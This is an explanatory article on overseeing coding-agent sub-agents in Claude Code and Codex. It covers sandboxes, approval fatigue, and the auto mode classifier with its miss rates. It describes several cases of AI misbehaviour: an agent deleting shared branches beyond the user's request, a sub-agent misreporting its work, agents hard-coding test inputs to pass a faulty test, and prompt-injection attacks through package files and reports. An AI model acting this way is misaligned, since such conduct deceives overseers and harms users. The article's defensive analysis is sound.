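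Sub-agents that start their own sub-agents appear as a tree. The developer can open any of them, read its conversation and send it a message. The developer can also set the nesting limit to one layer so that sub-agents can't delegate further. A successful sub-agent disappears from the panel as soon as it finishes, even if a shell command it started is still running in the background.

The full record of a sub-agent's work stays in a separate file on the developer's computer. Compacting the main conversation doesn't affect this file, but Claude Code deletes it after 30 days by default. A team that discovers a problem two months later will have the code's history but no record of what the sub-agent read or ran, unless it has extended the period or copied the files. Claude Code can run a script whenever a sub-agent stops, and that script could copy the file. If a sub-agent had to finish on a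 fallback model, a line at the top of its report records the switch.

### How Codex differs

Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox typically confines Codex to the current workspace, and network access is off by default. A separate policy determines when Codex must stop and ask.

According to OpenAI, Codex sub-agents inherit the sandbox policy, and their approval requests can appear while the user is looking at the main thread. *The Official Codex Subagents Documentation* (Vaughan, 2026) adds that each request shows its source, and that the user can press a key to inspect the sub-agent's thread before deciding. A developer can also give an explorer a read-only sandbox. This is stricter than removing its editing tools, because the operating system blocks writes from any command.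 Claude Code also has a sandbox for shell commands, but developers configure it separately from a sub-agent's tools.

As of May 2026, Codex ran up to six threads at once and allowed one layer of sub-agents by default, compared with Claude Code's current limits of 20 sub-agents and three layers. Fewer agents and layers give a person less to follow. When many agents are running, Codex waits for all the results and returns one combined response (OpenAI), so a user who wants the separate findings has to open the threads.

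Codex can also pass approval requests to an automatic reviewer. OpenAI uses this setting for its own work, where it also requires Codex to stay in the sandbox and to get approval before accessing unfamiliar domains.

### One request from start to finish

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The table shows a hypothetical version in which a sub-agent does the work.

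| Stage | Example | How the user's intent can be lost | Who or what can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | "Clean up old branches" | It doesn't say which branches, or where | The developer can be more specific or ask for a plan |
| Brief | "Delete branches unused for 90 days, including on the server" | The main agent's guess becomes a definite instruction | In auto mode, the classifier can refuse the hand-off |
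| Search | The sub-agent lists branches and dates | An unused branch may hold a colleague's paused work | The developer can open the record, but no approval is necessary |
| Deletion | One shell command removes 14 branches | The brief makes the command look authorised | The developer, the classifier, a rule that blocks the command, or the server's own permissions |
| Report | "Removed 14 old branches" | It omits that they were on the shared server | In auto mode, the classifier can add a warning |
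| Answer | "The cleanup is finished" | The developer has no reason to ask more | The developer can read the record, but the deletion has already happened |

The most dangerous point is the brief, because it takes the place of the user's message in the sub-agent's conversation. If the brief calls for a deletion, the deletion looks like something the user requested, and any check that reads only that conversation will treat it that way.

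A person can probably intervene best before the brief is written. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 percent of permission prompts. Some of the rejected plans must have been turned down over design rather than danger, but a developer who reads "delete old branches on the server" in a plan can see the whole task and has a good chance to object.

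### The checks in auto mode

Auto mode lets an agent read files, search and edit inside the project without a classifier check. Anthropic exempts project edits because developers can review them through version control. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and starting a sub-agent.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain hostile text. As a result, the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the agent may have looked it up or invented it.

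The classifier runs twice when work is delegated. It first checks the brief, while it can still compare it with the user's request, and can block the delegation. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions and its report, because a sub-agent with a harmless brief may have read something hostile while working. If the second check finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report, but with a security warning.

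The first check can prevent harm, while the second mostly helps the main agent decide how far to trust the result. The second check's warning goes to the main agent, which may not mention it to the developer. This check can't undo the sub-agent's actions, but the classifier will have checked each of the riskier ones before it ran.

Anthropic has since extended the classifier to messages that agents send each other. When Anthropic's server is reviewing actions, Claude Code blocks any action for which the server returns no verdict. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer, or stops if the run is unattended.

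In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the system. After the company gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

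In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from its own tests, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) as consent to overwrite the branch's history. Hand-offs make this mistake more likely, since the main agent can write its own guess into a brief as firmly as a real instruction. The check on outgoing briefs is therefore sensible, but Anthropic's figures don't show separately how often it works.

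### People and classifiers as approvers

Anthropic also tested how well people catch dangerous commands. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

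Sub-agents can cause this fatigue sooner. If 20 of them each ask for permission three times, the developer must answer 60 prompts from agents whose work they haven't been following. Each prompt is also harder to judge because the conversation that led to it is somewhere else.

The comparison probably overstates the advantage of auto mode. The testers worked in a practice environment where a mistake could not hurt them, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. That evidence comes from real work, but the developers chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, a catch rate as low as 13.6 percent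 suggests that routine prompts are weak protection.

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. It accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reads every prompt. A team might sensibly let the classifier handle routine commands and review plans, deployments and deletions itself.

InfoQ (2026) quotes Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, who points out that most governance documents still name a human as the approver. But the approver is now usually another Claude model, and the previous section showed that different models often make the same mistakes.

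### Limited tools and hidden work

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to allow a year earlier. Read-only tools reduce the potential damage.

Even with read-only access, a sub-agent that can read a password file and send web requests can leak the password. An explorer rarely needs network access, so a sandbox that blocks that access is worth having even when the sub-agent can't edit files.

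A fresh reviewer may catch a mistake that the author missed, but delegation also moves much more of the work out of view. In the engineer's logs described earlier, the main conversation received 106 reports from 1,334 sub-agent requests. Few developers would read the full records without a specific reason, and a failed search doesn't give them one if the agent answers confidently anyway, as usually happened in the study of code questions.

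### Hostile text in a report

Suppose a sub-agent is examining a third-party package in which one file contains an instruction to upload the project's passwords. In auto mode, a separate check scans the file's text before it reaches the sub-agent and adds a warning if the text looks like an attack. If the sub-agent still copies the instruction into its report, the scan of sub-agent reports may make it harmless. If text imitates the harness's own messages, this scan inserts a backslash so that the main agent's model reads it as ordinary text. The scan also flags any mention of settings that would turn off permission checks.

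The scan checks text for patterns and does not determine whether it is malicious. If the main agent follows an instruction that gets through, the resulting tool call still has to pass the session's normal permission checks, few of which remain in bypassPermissions mode.

Trajectory Labs tested such attacks for Anthropic in July 2026, with ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.8 percent succeeded with the automatic reviewer and 19 percent with full access and no reviewer. But Claude's average was 0.09 percent even in bypassPermissions mode, so most of its advantage came from the models rather than auto mode. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. The scenarios used web and browser tools, and they didn't test whether an attack is more likely to succeed when it arrives in a sub-agent's report.

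A false statement may be harder to stop than an instruction. An attacker could add a comment to a vulnerable function claiming that another part of the program has already checked the input, and a careless sub-agent could then report that the function is safe. That report would contain no command, no imitation of the harness and no dangerous action, so these checks would have nothing obvious to flag. For security work, the brief should include an instruction to treat comments as claims to verify, and the report should give the location of the code that supports each conclusion so that the main agent or a person can open it.

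### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also mislead each other without an attacker. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, in which agents cheat on a task to pass an automatic check. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and preregistered each one, recording its design and predictions beforehand.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited changing the tests or writing code to handle particular test inputs. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem. It could also cheat, for example by writing a program that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer.

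In most experiments the agents also had a shared record of their teammates' code. The harness marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected if it failed. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used for about four fifths of the agents. These results come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
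|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, but told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat in the record after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The 94 percent comes from teams that produced their own records, where a problem that led one agent to cheat may have led its teammates to cheat too. A later experiment avoided this by deliberately adding cheats to the record. Adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent with Luna, from 9 to 86 percent with GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent with GPT-5.6 Terra. The accepted cheat therefore caused a large increase, although with Luna much of the rise above the 7 percent for agents working alone came from a single sentence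 about how acceptance worked.

Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may look like permission, and that even a rejected one shows the agent a method that works. Both probably contribute, since agents copied the same code far more often when the word "accepted" appeared beside it.

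Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent still copied one recorded as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

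The results also vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another 2026 study found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result may not hold for every Claude model or every task.

### Search helpers and Vaid's teams

A main agent with a few search sub-agents is quite different from these teams. Vaid's agents were equals, all working on the same problem and reading each other's solutions. Search sub-agents usually have different questions and don't see each other's reports. They also write no code and have no tests to pass, so they have little to gain from this kind of cheating.

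According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when each treats the other as a tool, with a clear request and result, and have more trouble as long-lived equals with no hierarchy. A search sub-agent fits the first description.

One of Vaid's smaller experiments is closer to delegated searching. Agents working alone were shown a cheat as unlabelled code with no author, much as a main agent might see code that an explorer had found. Cheating rose from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60. This suggests that an honest search could still spread a bad method already in the project, though far less strongly than an accepted entry in a team's record would.

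The resemblance is much closer when sub-agents write code. Suppose one gets a difficult test to pass by writing code that recognises the test's input, reports that all tests pass, and the main agent keeps the change. The next sub-agent to work in that part of the project will find the code there, apparently approved, so the project serves as the shared record. When a reviewer finds such code, the team should remove it before starting more agents, because a comment rejecting it would leave the method visible to them. Vaid did not test removal, but the recommendation follows from the results.

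Giving a sub-agent a separate conversation may make it less likely to pick up a habit of cheating, provided that the brief and the code don't pass the habit on. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

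Every task in the study had a test that was impossible to pass honestly, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results therefore don't show how often a first cheat appears in ordinary projects. Still, they give teams good reason to tell sub-agents that reporting a faulty test is acceptable, and to judge finished code partly with tests the agents haven't seen.

### A team too large for human approval

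*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The team took 28.7 hours to reproduce a proof that Anthropic had published two months earlier. It worked without a person approving each action or a researcher directing the work. If each helper had asked a person one question an hour, there would have been more than 28,000 questions.

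Anthropic used several layers of protection instead. Each agent had its own sandbox with no internet access. Its only outside connection was a gateway that passed requests to the Claude model, the shared code and a shared database. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, whereas ordinary auto mode lets edits inside the project skip this check. A second monitor reviewed all the team's actions outside the live run.

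Agents used the shared database, like Vaid's record, to share notes and list finished work, but the test for accepting work was much stronger. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so an agent could not get a false proof accepted by recognising a few test inputs. Most software has no comparable check, so a web application can pass all its tests and still leak data.

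The experiment shows that a very large team can finish a difficult task under these restrictions. Its success is weak evidence of how many harmful actions the classifier and monitor would catch, since the agents could do the job without the internet or any live system. A coding assistant that installs packages, changes a database or deploys a website needs some of the access that Anthropic was able to remove here. In a smaller team, a person can approve each of those actions, which wasn't possible with a team this large.
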